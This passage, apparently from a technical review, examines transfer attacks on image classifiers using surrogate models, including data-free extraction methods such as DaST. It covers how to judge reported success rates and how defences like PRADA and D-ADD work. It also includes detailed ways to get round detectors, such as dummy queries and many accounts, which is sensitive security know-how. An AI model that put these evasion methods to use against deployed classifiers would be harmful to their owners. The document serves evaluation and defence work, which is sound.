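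One explanation is that a surrogate trained on other photographs can work if it learns what makes an image typical of its class for the target too. It may learn this from cat photographs on another website but not from cartoon cats. Successful attacks don't prove this explanation, since fine-tuning could also help by making the surrogate's gradients smoother.

Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates transferred better than ordinary ones, and they trained them with perturbations of only 2/255. This fits the finding in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that training with small perturbations quickly makes a surrogate smoother while hardly reducing gradient similarity. With larger perturbations, the gain in smoothness levels off and gradient similarity keeps falling.

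Awad and colleagues point to the features these models use as an explanation. They mapped which pixels influenced each model's answer for a photograph of an ostrich. An adversarially trained DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. They argue that more models share whole-object features, but a few such maps are weak evidence.

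In their results, surrogates trained to avoid fragile, non-robust features did better against ordinary targets. This complicates the idea that attacks transfer only because models share those features, since avoiding them should then have made the surrogates do worse. The surrogates' greater smoothness could explain the result, as could a close connection between robust and non-robust features.

### Variation between training runs

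Even two surrogates with the same architecture and training data can produce different attacks, because each starts from different random weights. Katzir and Elovici (2021) measured this in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* with 102 VGG-19 classifiers trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, using two as surrogates and 100 as targets. For each surrogate, they altered 100 test images in 100 ways, using the same attack settings for both.

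They then checked whether matching adversarial images had the same result on each target. The results agreed 80% of the time for untargeted attacks and 82% for targeted attacks. Much of this agreement came from images that fooled no target. Without those images, agreement fell to 27% and 14%.

Despite these figures, the surrogates' overall success rates could still have been similar. Suppose one surrogate fools the target on images 1 to 60 out of 100, and another fools it on images 41 to 100. Both have a success rate of 60%, but they have the same result on only 20 images. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, the overall success rate of the ordinary surrogate in the table varied by about 3.5 points over three runs.

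The attack that Katzir and Elovici used may also exaggerate the effect of chance. It stops very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, so a small shift in the target's boundary can make its adversarial examples fail. Demontis and colleagues note that attacks transfer better when they use the full perturbation budget to make the surrogate misclassify with high confidence. BIM and PGD are closer to this type of attack.

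Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker can't predict whether a particular image will fool the target, and that transfer attacks are therefore little threat when failure has serious consequences for the attacker. This is reasonable when the attacker has one chance to get past an airport's face recognition system, but it doesn't reassure the owner of a classifier that an attacker can try to fool thousands of times.

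### Good attacks from a poor classifier

DaST's CIFAR-10 surrogate is the hardest case to explain. It classified only about 25% of test images correctly, but its BIM attacks succeeded about 60% of the time, as often as those from a model trained on real data. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* counts a transfer only if both models classify the original image correctly, so under that definition this surrogate's transfer rate could not exceed about 25%. Unless the target was unusually inaccurate, more than half of the successful attacks must have started from images the surrogate misclassified.

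The first candidate explanation is that the surrogate's gradients were useful even though its answers were wrong. A simple example shows that this is mathematically possible. Suppose a target distinguishes cats from frogs, and an attacker has a copy of it that differs only in having a large constant added to the frog logit, so that it answers "frog" to every image. The constant does not change how the logits depend on the pixels, so for any image, the gradients of the two models' losses point in the same direction. If the target gives a cat photograph logits of 5 for cat and 1 for frog, the copy might give it 5 and 11, and so already answer "frog". An attack on the copy that lowers the cat logit by 3 and raises the frog logit by 3 has the same effect on the target's logits, which become 2 for cat and 4 for frog, so the target's answer changes to "frog".

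A surrogate trained on generated images could have a milder form of this problem. It might learn which patterns raise or lower each class score but combine them badly on real photographs. Several studies have tested the link between aligned gradients and transfer, and it is well supported for accurate surrogates. The experiments in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* make this explanation plausible but don't confirm it, because they don't cover a surrogate with 25% accuracy.

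DaST matched a surrogate trained on real data, but that baseline was probably typical rather than strong. The baseline succeeded about 59% of the time, with an average ℓ₂ change of 1.01. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, an ordinary surrogate attacking the same type of target succeeded 42.3% of the time with a budget of 4/255 and 71.4% with 8/255. These budgets allow ℓ₂ changes of at most 0.87 and 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, so the baseline falls between the two results. A surrogate trained on real data using SAM with Jacobian regularisation did much better, reaching 70.1% and 96.6% at the same budgets. This comparison is indirect because the attacks and the surrogates' architectures differed.

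Similar architecture doesn't explain this result well, because the surrogate was a ResNet and the target was a VGG. Architecture matters in other cases. Awad and colleagues found strong transfer between closely related ordinary models, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, and DaST's BIM attacks worked best with a VGG surrogate.

The success rates of the surrogate and its baseline could easily have fallen within half a point of each other by chance, because ordinary surrogates vary by a few points between runs and DaST's training is much less stable. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the surrogate's overall success, because Sun and colleagues and Beetham and colleagues also obtained effective attacks from surrogates that were inaccurate or trained without real images.

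The most likely explanation is that the surrogate's gradients are useful and that the baseline was easier to match than its real training data suggests. The evidence that such gradients are useful is stronger in general than for DaST itself. A direct test would be to measure the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and the target's gradients on real test images, separately for images the surrogate classifies correctly and incorrectly.

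## Checking a reported success rate

DaST's CIFAR-10 result looks less impressive next to a stronger baseline, and many other published success rates need to be reinterpreted once someone checks how researchers obtained them. Some checks require only the published paper, so an evaluator should do those before using millions of queries to rerun an attack.

The evaluator should first check that the reported figure measures attack success. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish between a thief, who wants a surrogate that does the task well (accuracy), and an attacker on reconnaissance, who wants one that gives the same answers as the target (fidelity). Neither measure shows how many adversarial images would transfer. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, chose the thief's aim for MetaDFME and measured only accuracy.

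Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers and found that no measure appeared in all of them. They recommend reporting both accuracy and fidelity. They also recommend reporting the target's accuracy, since a surrogate with 70% accuracy is close to a target with 71% but far below one with 95%.

### 1. What counts as success, and on which images

In *Back in Black*, Mahmood and colleagues define the success rate over X, the set of test images that the target classifies correctly. With x′ for the altered image, y for the true class and T for the target, the strictest version is:

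α = |{ x ∈ X : T(x′) ≠ y, queries used ≤ q, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }| / |X|

An attack on an image succeeds only if the target gives a wrong answer, the attacker uses at most q queries, and the change to the image is no larger than ε. Many papers drop one or two of these conditions. Against the same type of ImageNet classifier, the Square attack had a success rate of 92.2% with an ℓ₂ change of at most 5, while ZO-ADMM, another score-based attack, had 100% with no limit on the change. Because the limits differed, ZO-ADMM's higher rate is not evidence that it is the stronger attack.

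Oliynyk and colleagues instead calculate the success rate over only the altered images that fool the surrogate. Suppose the target correctly classifies 1,000 images, and the attacker's changes fool the surrogate on 600 of them. The target misclassifies 420 of those 600 and 30 of the other 400. The success rate is 45% over all 1,000 images and 70% over the 600 that fool the surrogate. The 70% figure is useful to an attacker who can choose which images to submit, but it overstates the risk for any particular image.

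Targeted success rates need the same care. Zhou and colleagues excluded only images that the target model already assigned to the desired class, so their targeted tests could include images that the model had misclassified as another class.

### 2. The norm and size of the budget

Oliynyk and colleagues found that the perturbation limits in 12 papers that measured transfer ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 on a 0-to-1 scale, although most of the papers used FGSM or PGD. They warn that the perturbation size may affect the success rate more than the surrogate's training method does.

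Suya and colleagues found that almost every attack on an ordinary model approaches 100% success if the perturbation budget is large enough, which hides the differences between attacks. When they halved the budget from 16/255 to 8/255, some success rates fell below 60%.

The norm used to limit the perturbation also matters. In the results that Mahmood and colleagues compiled, the Square attack on a ResNet-50 needed an average of 73 queries with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, and 616 with an ℓ₂ budget of 5. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 0.05 gives an ℓ₂ distance of 19.4, so the ℓ∞ budget allows much larger changes overall.

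An evaluator should also ask for the success rate of random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation. In the tests with a chest X-ray surrogate, noise alone changed 61% of the target's answers, which made the attack's 88% fooling rate much less impressive.

### 3. The strength of the baseline

A new method can easily beat a baseline that has less information. For example, ODS-RGF uses the gradients of several surrogates to choose its queries, but its developers compared it with the Square attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues used the same four surrogates with the Square attack in a simple way. They first tried adversarial images crafted on the surrogates, then ran the Square attack only on the images that failed to transfer.

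| Attack | Surrogates used | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square | Four | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF seemed to halve the number of queries its baseline needed, but an improved version of that baseline needed less than a tenth as many as ODS-RGF. Data-free papers can have a similar problem. For example, Shi and colleagues allowed only 5,000 queries for methods designed to use millions.

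The baseline attack also needs to run long enough to work. When Suya and colleagues ran targeted transfer attacks beyond the usual 40 steps, the success rate of one, MIDI-FGSM, rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. MIDI-FGSM was slightly less successful than a rival attack after the same number of steps, but more successful after the same amount of time because each of its steps took about half as long.

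Stopping as soon as an image fools the surrogate is also a mistake. In these tests, success on the surrogate reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising. The surrogate's loss wasn't a reliable guide either. Against one adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, but the surrogate's loss kept rising.

Suya and colleagues recommend running each attack until its success on the target levels off, and comparing attacks by running time instead of steps. They also recommend harder tests, such as targeted attacks, small budgets and adversarially trained targets. This is good advice for a model owner who wants to know the worst case. But an attacker who can't query the target can't see when success levels off, so the highest measured rate may overstate what they would achieve.

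### 4. The gap in architecture

Papers often say that the surrogate and target have different architectures, but the two may still be closely related. The most common pairing in the counts by Oliynyk and colleagues is a ResNet-18 surrogate with a ResNet-34 target, and these models differ mainly in depth. At least 27 of the 38 surrogates they list for ResNet-34 targets were also ResNets. The surrogate's architecture can greatly affect the success rate. In DaST's attacks on a VGG-16, BIM succeeded about three times as often with a VGG-13 surrogate as with a ResNet-18. An evaluator should look for at least one surrogate from the target's family and one from another.

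Shared pre-training can make two models more alike than their architectures suggest. Only seven of the 47 papers stated whether the target started from pre-trained weights, and only 18 stated this for the surrogate. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a high success rate comes from the attack or from both models having started with the same weights.

### 5. The spread over repeated runs

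A single success rate has random error from at least two sources, the choice of test images and variation in training. With about 9,000 images, a rate near 60% has a 95% margin of error of about one point, so the choice of images alone makes DaST's 59.71% indistinguishable from its baseline's 59.18%.

The other source, training, can matter far more. Suppose five surrogates trained the same way have success rates of 52%, 55%, 60%, 63% and 70%. The average is 60%, with a standard deviation of seven points, but a paper that reports only the best run would give 70%. Testing more images on that surrogate would measure its success rate more precisely, but the rate would still be above the average for surrogates trained this way.

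Fixing the random seed may not solve the problem. Jagielski and colleagues found that small variations in a graphics processor's calculations prevented them from training two identical models. An evaluator should therefore ask for several complete runs, each with a newly trained generator, and for the number of runs that failed.

### 6. Queries before and during the attack

DaST makes millions of queries to train its surrogate, but none while crafting adversarial images. The formula by Mahmood and colleagues leaves out the training queries because it counts only those used to make each adversarial image. Their review also compares a 74% success rate for a transfer attack on CIFAR-10 with 99.8% for RayS, a decision-based attack. RayS can keep querying the target until it finds an image that works, while a transfer attack submits an image without such feedback. The comparison is therefore fair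 for an attacker with unlimited queries but not for one with a single attempt.

Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the number of queries an attack needs from the query budget, which is the most queries the attacker can make. They recommend that the total include queries used to label validation images. By the same reasoning, it should also include queries used for tuning and failed runs. If an attacker needs five runs of 20 million queries each to get one good surrogate, the total is 100 million queries.

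The reviewers also divide the number of queries by the size of the target's training set. Data-free attacks that use millions of queries typically need at least 100 for each training image. DaST's 20 million queries come to about 333 for each of MNIST's 60,000 training images. The reviewers cite a survey of practitioners in which most deployed models accepted no outside queries, and some of the others accepted fewer than 100 or 1,000. But unlimited access was the second most common answer, so a large query count does not rule out an attack.

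### Real images in the choice of surrogate

DaST trains without real images, but its stopping rule needs them to measure the surrogate's accuracy and attack success rate. The printed algorithm continues while these two measures do not increase, but Zhou and colleagues presumably meant training to stop when the measures stop increasing. Measuring the attack success rate also requires a query to the target for each altered image.

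If the attacker tested 10,000 altered images at each of 100 points during training, these tests would add a million queries. Zhou and colleagues report that success against the Azure model levelled off after 20 million queries with labels and two million with probabilities. They found these totals by plotting the attack success rate, so an attacker without test images would not know when to stop training. They do not say whether the totals include the queries needed for the plot.

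The choice of checkpoint, a copy of the surrogate saved during training, can change the result considerably, as the accuracy swings in the DisGUIDE rerun showed. Nguyen and colleagues say no earlier data-free method had addressed this problem. MetaDFME reduces the swings, so the choice matters less, but it does not identify the best checkpoint. DisGUIDE's original training schedule lowers the learning rate towards the end, which should make the last checkpoint a safer choice.

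Pal and colleagues use part of their query budget to have the target label validation images. This works if the attacker has suitable proxy images. With generated images, a high score may only mean that the surrogate has learned to classify the generator's output.

An attacker with a few real images could instead test each checkpoint directly. With 100 altered images per checkpoint, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, which is usually enough to distinguish a 50% surrogate from a 75% one. Testing ten checkpoints would take 1,000 queries, far fewer than training takes. But the attack would no longer be strictly data-free, and the test images could alert the target's owner.

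To test a data-free attack fairly, the evaluator should fix the query budget in advance and report the success rate at the last checkpoint. The rate at the best checkpoint is worth reporting separately, as an estimate of what a lucky or better-informed attacker could achieve.

### When a surrogate saves queries

Training a surrogate has a large initial cost, while attacking the target directly costs queries for every image. Suppose training takes Q queries and the surrogate's attacks succeed with probability s_S. A direct attack uses q queries per image on average and succeeds with probability s_D, so each success costs q/s_D queries. The two approaches cost the same per success after this many attacked images:

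N = Q · s_D / (q · s_S)

Zhou and colleagues compared DaST with two direct attacks on the Azure digit model. One of them, the Boundary attack, needs only labels. It used 670.54 queries per image and succeeded 100% of the time. DaST's label-only surrogate took 20 million queries to train and succeeded 98.35% of the time, so it saves queries only after about 30,000 images.

When the target returned probabilities, training the surrogate took two million queries, and BIM succeeded 96.42% of the time. The direct attack, a greedy local search, used 297.07 queries per image but succeeded only 40.51% of the time. The surrogate therefore uses fewer queries per successful attack once the attacker targets more than about 2,800 images. Without the adjustment for success rates, that threshold would be about 6,700.

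The direct attacks in these comparisons were already weak or old in 2020. The table repeats the calculation with the Square attack from 2019 and RayS from 2020, using query counts compiled by Mahmood and colleagues. In 2023, Suya and colleagues still considered these two among the best attacks of their kinds for a fixed perturbation budget.

| DaST surrogate | Direct attack | Queries per image | Direct success | Break-even |
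|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 20 million queries | Boundary | 671 | 100% | 30,300 images |
| Labels, 20 million queries | RayS, on Inception v3 | 748 | 98.9% | 26,900 images |
| Probabilities, 2 million queries | Greedy local search | 297 | 40.51% | 2,800 images |
| Probabilities, 2 million queries | Square, on Inception v3 | 197 | 99.7% | 10,500 images |
| Probabilities, 2 million queries | Square, on ResNet-50 | 73 | 100% | 28,400 images |

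When the target returns probabilities, replacing the greedy search with the Square attack makes the break-even point four to ten times as high. An attack that needs fewer queries would raise it further. The RayS result is close to the Boundary result, but RayS was tested on large photographs and might need fewer queries against a simple digit classifier.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

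- The averages for the direct attacks include queries spent on images that failed. If they cover only the successes, a direct attack costs more than the table assumes and the surrogate pays off sooner.
- The attacker can replace a failed image with another one. Someone who must alter a particular image may care more about the success rate than the number of queries.
- The perturbations are comparable. DaST and the Boundary attack made changes of almost the same size, but the greedy search made slightly smaller ones, and the Square and RayS results come from a different dataset.
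- One training run is enough, and the target does not change while the attacker uses the surrogate.
- Every query carries the same cost and risk. Zhou and colleagues argue that DaST's queries are harder to track because each is a different image, while a direct attack repeatedly sends variants of one image.

A fair update should also replace DaST with a newer surrogate method. Zhang and colleagues reported success on every image against an Azure digit model after 9,200 queries. Such a surrogate would break even with the Boundary attack on queries after 14 images. Pei and colleagues found a much weaker result on MNIST, about 34% success after 20,000 queries. If that result held for the Azure model, the break-even point would still be about 90 images. The number of training queries therefore matters more here than the uncertainty in the success rate.

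The attacker can also combine the two approaches by trying the surrogate's images first and using direct queries only for those that fail, as Suya and colleagues did with the Square attack. If the attacker built the surrogate without queries, this saves queries as soon as one image transfers.

### Comparing results from different papers

Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks into 24 groups by the attacker's data, what the target returns, and whether the two architectures match. A quarter of the groups contain no papers, and none contains more than 11 of the 47 papers. They consider comparisons fair only within a group, so most published attacks can be fairly compared with only a few others. They also encourage researchers to publish negative results and to share code and enough detail for others to repeat the experiments.

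Suya and colleagues also want attacks compared under the same assumptions, but they recommend including attacks that need less information. In one of their tests, the target returned its top class and that class's score. They adapted the Square attack to use this score, and the adapted version beat the previous best attack for this setting. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly did better than both.

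A strict rule against comparing different groups would have hidden this weakness. When an attack with less information wins, the better-informed attack is probably failing to use some of its information, though a loss is little evidence of which method is better designed. A data-free attack can usefully be compared in this way with a surrogate built without any queries, since access to the target's answers should at least improve on that surrogate's results.

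## What the owner of a model can do

The owner of a classifier can defend it when queries arrive, when the model answers them, or during training. The first two kinds of defence only limit what an attacker gains from queries, so even if they work perfectly, the attacker can still build a surrogate without querying the model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also covers ownership verification, such as watermarks that help show that a suspect model derives from the owner's. This helps against someone who sells a copy, but a transfer attacker can keep the surrogate private.

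Most tests of these defences measure the surrogate's accuracy, because the researchers want to prevent model theft. An inaccurate surrogate can still produce effective attacks, so a defence that lowers its accuracy may do little to prevent transfer attacks.

### Limiting the number of queries

Under a cap of 1,000 queries a day, DaST's 20 million queries would take almost 55 years. The 5,000 queries that Shi and colleagues used to fine-tune a surrogate would take five days, and by their figures that surrogate was already 80.6% accurate before any queries. A cap therefore works well against attackers who have to train a generator from nothing, but poorly against those who already have good images. It also blocks honest customers who have many images to classify. Attackers can open more accounts, although *D-ADD* notes that services commonly limit the number of accounts per user.

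### Looking for unnatural patterns

A detector can also look at how a client's queries relate to one another. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, do this in three steps:

1. For each new query, the detector measures the distance to the closest stored query from the same client that the target put in the same class.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards those more than three standard deviations from the average.
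3. It computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 if the remaining distances follow a normal distribution, and raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold.

The distances between honest clients' images tend to follow a roughly normal distribution. Jacobian-based augmentation instead moves every image by a fixed amount, so many distances cluster around the same value. For a digit with 784 pixels, a step of 0.1 per pixel puts the new image about 2.8 away from the old one (0.1 × √784).

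Against an MNIST target, PRADA detected this attack after 120 queries, 100 of which were the attacker's real seed images, and raised no false alarms on simulated honest clients. Against a traffic-sign target, detection took 430 queries. The PRADA paper's own stronger attack, which takes larger steps towards randomly chosen classes, went undetected at the threshold that gave no false alarms on traffic signs. A stricter threshold detected it after 440 queries, but also raised many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed each sign repeatedly as it approached.

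If the owner blocks the client when the alarm goes off, the attacker is left with a surrogate trained on little more than the seed images. The table shows how much this reduces targeted transfer at a perturbation budget of 64/255.

| Target | Attack | Seed images only | About 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Jacobian-based augmentation | 1.2% | 10.6% |
| MNIST | Juuti and colleagues' attack | 6.5% | 39.3% |
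| Traffic signs | Jacobian-based augmentation | 2.4% | 41.1% |
| Traffic signs | Juuti and colleagues' attack | 16.9% | 84.8% |

Untargeted attacks on the traffic signs succeeded 91% of the time with only five real images per class and the target's labels. That takes 215 queries, about half as many as PRADA needed to raise an alarm, but the perturbation budget is large enough to make the changes to the images visible.

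The main objection to PRADA is that an attacker who knows how it works can avoid detection. Juuti and colleagues considered an attacker who knows even the threshold and adds dummy queries to make the distances between queries look normal. They estimate that this takes three to ten dummy queries for each attack query. For example, 1,600 attack queries against the MNIST model needed 14,274 dummies. The true number could be higher, because they calculated the distances the dummies should have but did not create the images, and several simple ways of creating them failed. Spreading the queries over several accounts is easier. PRADA does not test the first 100 queries from each account, so 16 accounts could send 1,600 queries without being tested.

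PRADA also works less well against attackers who send real photographs. *D-ADD* tested it on accounts that sent images from an unrelated public dataset. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, PRADA scored 63.0 for an MNIST target, 50.0 for Fashion-MNIST and 41.8 for CIFAR-10, but 85.5 for CIFAR-100 and 97.5 for flowers. The paper promotes a rival detector, but the result makes sense because the distances between unaltered photographs are natural whoever sends them.

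### Whether varied queries are harder to trace

Zhou and colleagues claim that DaST's queries are harder to trace than those of a direct attack because each is a different image, but they did not test any detector. The claim is reasonable for detectors that look for many variants of one image, like those the Boundary attack sends. But other data-free methods, such as MAZE and DFME, resend each image with a tiny change to estimate a gradient, so an owner who compares each query with earlier ones could find the near-copies.

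DaST's images are varied, but most look nothing like what a digit or animal classifier normally receives. The detector in *D-ADD* looks for this kind of difference. For each account, it stores the target's internal features for the last 16 or 32 queries and groups them by predicted class. It then compares each group with the training images of that class:

score = Σ_c (n_c / N) · F_c

Here n_c of the N stored queries fall in class c, and F_c is the squared Fréchet distance between the two sets of features, which grows as their averages and spreads get further apart. With a single feature, F_c is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the training images have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the account's queries have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, F_c is 4.25. When the score passes a threshold,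 the account gets random answers.

This defence reduced the accuracy of DFME and DFMS surrogates for CIFAR-10 to about 10%, the same as guessing. The test did not include DaST, but its queries would probably stand out for the same reason. Varied images are therefore harder to link to one another, but not necessarily harder to recognise as an attack.

Realistic synthetic images could change this. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that defences can no longer assume that attack queries look unfamiliar, since attackers may have broad, relevant datasets of their own. The detector in *D-ADD* relies on a weaker form of this assumption, that honest queries are on average closer to the training data. At a threshold that accepted 95% of honest queries, the detector accepted at most 5.83% of attack queries in any test, even when the honest images came from a different dataset from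 the training data. The tests did not include images from a diffusion model. LCA's queries could be especially hard for such a detector to catch, because LCA keeps images on which the target's answer is stable, and these may also look familiar to the target.

In one test, on CIFAR-10, the attacker added 5,000 images from the target's own distribution to unrelated photographs. The surrogate's accuracy was 89.44% without the defence and 27.46% with it. The paper counts this as a success because mixing the two sets no longer helps the attacker. However, a surrogate trained on the 5,000 suitable images alone reached 70.48%, so an attacker who has such images can leave out the others.

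An attacker can again get around the defence by using many accounts. The paper estimates that a data-free attack with 20 million queries would need thousands of them. If each account received 16 of the model's real answers before the detector reacted, an attack with 5,000 queries would need about 310 accounts. The attacker could also detect the random answers by sending the same image twice, unless the owner always returns the same false answer for that image.

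The harm to honest users depends on the threshold. A threshold that accepts 95% of honest queries would give a random answer to one in twenty. The experiments on copying used a more lenient threshold, and the largest loss of accuracy was 0.37 points, on CIFAR-100. The paper's text gives the worst loss as below 0.1%, which is inconsistent with its table.

### Returning only labels

An owner can withhold the probabilities and return only the most likely class. Honest users then can't tell a borderline case from a clear one, so a doctor, for example, couldn't pick out the uncertain scans to review.

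Juuti and colleagues compared surrogates trained on the target's probabilities with surrogates trained only on its labels, using up to 50 real images per class and no synthetic ones. Probabilities raised the surrogate's agreement with the target by at most three points, but had a larger effect on transfer. With 50 images per class, they raised untargeted success on MNIST from 48% to 65% and targeted success on traffic signs from 25% to 35%. Untargeted success on traffic signs differed by at most four points. The researchers dismiss altering probabilities as a defence because a model can be copied without them, but they also conclude that withholding probabilities affects transfer.

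These results help explain why the effect varies so much between experiments. A label shows only which side of the target's decision boundary an image lies on. Probabilities also show how the target's scores vary from image to image, and the surrogate needs to reproduce this variation to have similar gradients. The loss of this information matters less in two situations:

- *The attack is easy.* If a large budget lets nearly every attack succeed, as on the traffic signs, better answers have little left to improve.
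- *The images lie near the boundaries.* A label is then more informative, which may be why Sun and colleagues lost under three points without probabilities.

DaST had neither advantage on CIFAR-10, and its success rate with BIM halved. Its better results with labels on the Azure model remain an exception.

### Altering the answers

Rounding the probabilities that the model returns is a milder option. It should particularly hurt methods that estimate gradients, because a tiny change to an image may change the probabilities by less than the rounding step. An attacker can avoid this problem with a method like Dual Students, which uses two surrogates and doesn't estimate the target's gradients.

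Prediction Poisoning (2020) alters the probabilities that the target returns so that training on them pushes the surrogate in the wrong direction. Suppose the target's true output is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the surrogate's is (0.45, 0.30, 0.25). Training on the true output would raise the surrogate's second score and lower its third. If the owner returns (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) instead, training lowers the second score and raises the third, although the top class is still correct.

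The attacker can respond to poisoned probabilities by keeping only the top class, as *D-ADD* notes. If the owner never changes that class, poisoning protects the model no better than returning only labels, and it gives honest users misleading probabilities where labels alone would give them none. Changing the top class would hurt the attacker more, but it would also give honest users wrong answers.

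Two later methods are designed to mislead only the attacker. Adaptive Misinformation trains a detector of unfamiliar inputs alongside the target, and a second model that returns wrong predictions for the queries the detector flags. Kariyappa and colleagues (2021) train a diverse ensemble of models together to give dissimilar predictions on unfamiliar images, so that the surrogate is trained on inconsistent predictions.

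The table shows how accurate Knockoff Nets surrogates were against these defences in *D-ADD*'s tests. The attacker saw the target's probabilities and knew its architecture.

| Target | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | Diverse ensemble | D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.23% | 83.5% | 51.34% | 10.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 48.67% | 27.5% | 15.28% | 10.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.11% | 77.2% | 68.50% | 12.42% |
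| CIFAR-100 | 49.31% | 51.0% | 41.16% | 3.15% |
| Flowers | 82.35% | 27.2% | 30.15% | 6.88% |

Adaptive Misinformation appears to have helped the attacker slightly on CIFAR-100. Its figures have one decimal place and the others have two, so they may come from separate runs. That could explain the apparent benefit to the attacker.

The researchers did not measure transfer. The ensemble left a CIFAR-10 surrogate with 68.50% accuracy. In tests by Beetham and colleagues, a label-only DFME surrogate with about the same accuracy produced PGD attacks that succeeded more than half the time. The two surrogates learned from different images, so the comparison shows only that a surrogate with this accuracy can produce effective attacks.

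### Training the model to resist copying

*Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents MeCo, a defence against attackers who generate their own images. MeCo trains the target to work with random changes to its inputs, which are meant to disrupt what the surrogate learns from the target's answers.

Such changes should especially harm DFME, which estimates gradients by dividing the difference between two answers by a step of 0.001. If randomness shifts that difference by 0.01, the estimated slope is off by 10. DFMS does not estimate the target's gradients. The table gives the surrogates' accuracy in *D-ADD*'s tests.

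| Target | DFME, no defence | DFME, MeCo | DFMS with labels, no defence | DFMS with labels, MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.85% | 79.98% | 97.95% | 98.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.51% | 70.20% | 73.78% | 74.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.12% | 77.25% | 89.01% | 80.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.27% | 22.12% | 68.71% | 65.85% |
| Flowers | 64.12% | 27.06% | 67.05% | 60.48% |

MeCo reduced DFME's performance by 14 to 37 points, but DFMS's by at most 8.5. The comparison doesn't show whether DFMS was affected less because it avoids gradient estimation or because small random changes rarely alter a label. In either case, an attacker can avoid most of the protection by switching to DFMS, an existing attack.

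The defense in *Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction* (Wang et al., 2024) makes the target's outputs sensitive to changes in its weights on simulated unfamiliar images, but stable on its training images. The paper reports lower surrogate accuracy whether the target returns labels or probabilities. The tests in *D-ADD* did not include this defense, so they offer no independent check of that result.

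Cheng and colleagues avoid the assumption that attack queries look unfamiliar. They replace the target T with a new model D and train D against a simulated surrogate S. With L for a measure of disagreement, x for a training image and x̃ for an altered one, D minimises:

L( T(x), D(x) ) − λ · L( S(x̃), D(x̃) )

The first term keeps D close to the original model. The second rewards outputs that S fails to reproduce, while S is trained to match them. The owner repeats this with several architectures and averages their outputs. Cheng and colleagues report that the result stays useful and is harder to copy. However, the altered images are crops, flips and colour changes of training images, so they resemble what honest users send. The weight λ determines how much accuracy on such images the owner gives up.

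Differential privacy, which limits how much any single training image can influence a model, seems to offer little protection. In one set of tests in *Marich* (2023), surrogates of privately trained targets were only about 2.3% to 7.4% less accurate.

### Stopping a surrogate built without queries

Query caps, query detectors and altered answers do nothing against an attacker who never queries the target while preparing. The detector PRADA needs more than 100 queries to identify an attack, and this attacker may submit only one image. The table shows which defences still apply and which of those researchers have tested against attackers who adapt to them.

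| Defence | Test against an attacker who adapts | Effect on a no-query surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Dummy queries | None |
| D-ADD | Suitable images mixed in, but not many accounts | None |
| Labels only | Many attacks designed for labels | None |
| Prediction Poisoning | None in *D-ADD*, which only describes a way around it | None |
| Adaptive Misinformation, diverse ensembles | None in *D-ADD* | None |
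| MeCo | None in *D-ADD*, though a label-only attack mostly got past it | Unknown, since random input changes might disrupt some adversarial images |
| Adversarial training | Adversarially trained surrogates | Often lowers success, but can raise it |

Owners can keep the architecture secret without affecting honest users. In MNIST tests by Juuti and colleagues, untargeted attacks succeeded less often in 19 of 20 pairings where the surrogate and target had different architectures than when the architectures matched, although two of the drops were below 1%. Those surrogates were built by querying the target, but a matching architecture should also help without queries. An attacker can still prepare surrogates with several architectures. Owners who started from a popular public encoder could also switch to a less common one, but they would have to retrain the model.

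Adversarial training is the only defence in the table that directly makes the target harder to fool. Tests by Serrano and colleagues suggest that its effect depends on which architectures are used to make the altered training images. On images from the dataset their deepfake detectors were trained on, attacks between architectures succeeded 68.7% of the time on average against ordinary detectors. Training with PGD images made with the detector's own architecture halved that rate, and training with PGD images from several architectures cut it to 14.4%. On faces from another dataset, even training with images from several architectures lowered the rate only from 55.8% to 54.1%.

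The protection also depended on whether the detectors had seen that kind of attack in training. When Serrano and colleagues trained them on two kinds of attack and tested them on the third, attacks transferred between architectures succeeded 39% to 40% of the time on the familiar dataset and 57% to 73% on the other. The training had little effect on honest users, as the detectors' ranking score on unaltered images from the familiar dataset fell from 95.4 to 94.3 at worst.

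All the surrogates in these tests had ordinary training. An attacker who expects a hardened target can harden the surrogate too. In tests by Awad and colleagues, this made attacks on hardened targets much stronger. Owners who rely on adversarial training should test it with hardened surrogates and with images from outside their own dataset.
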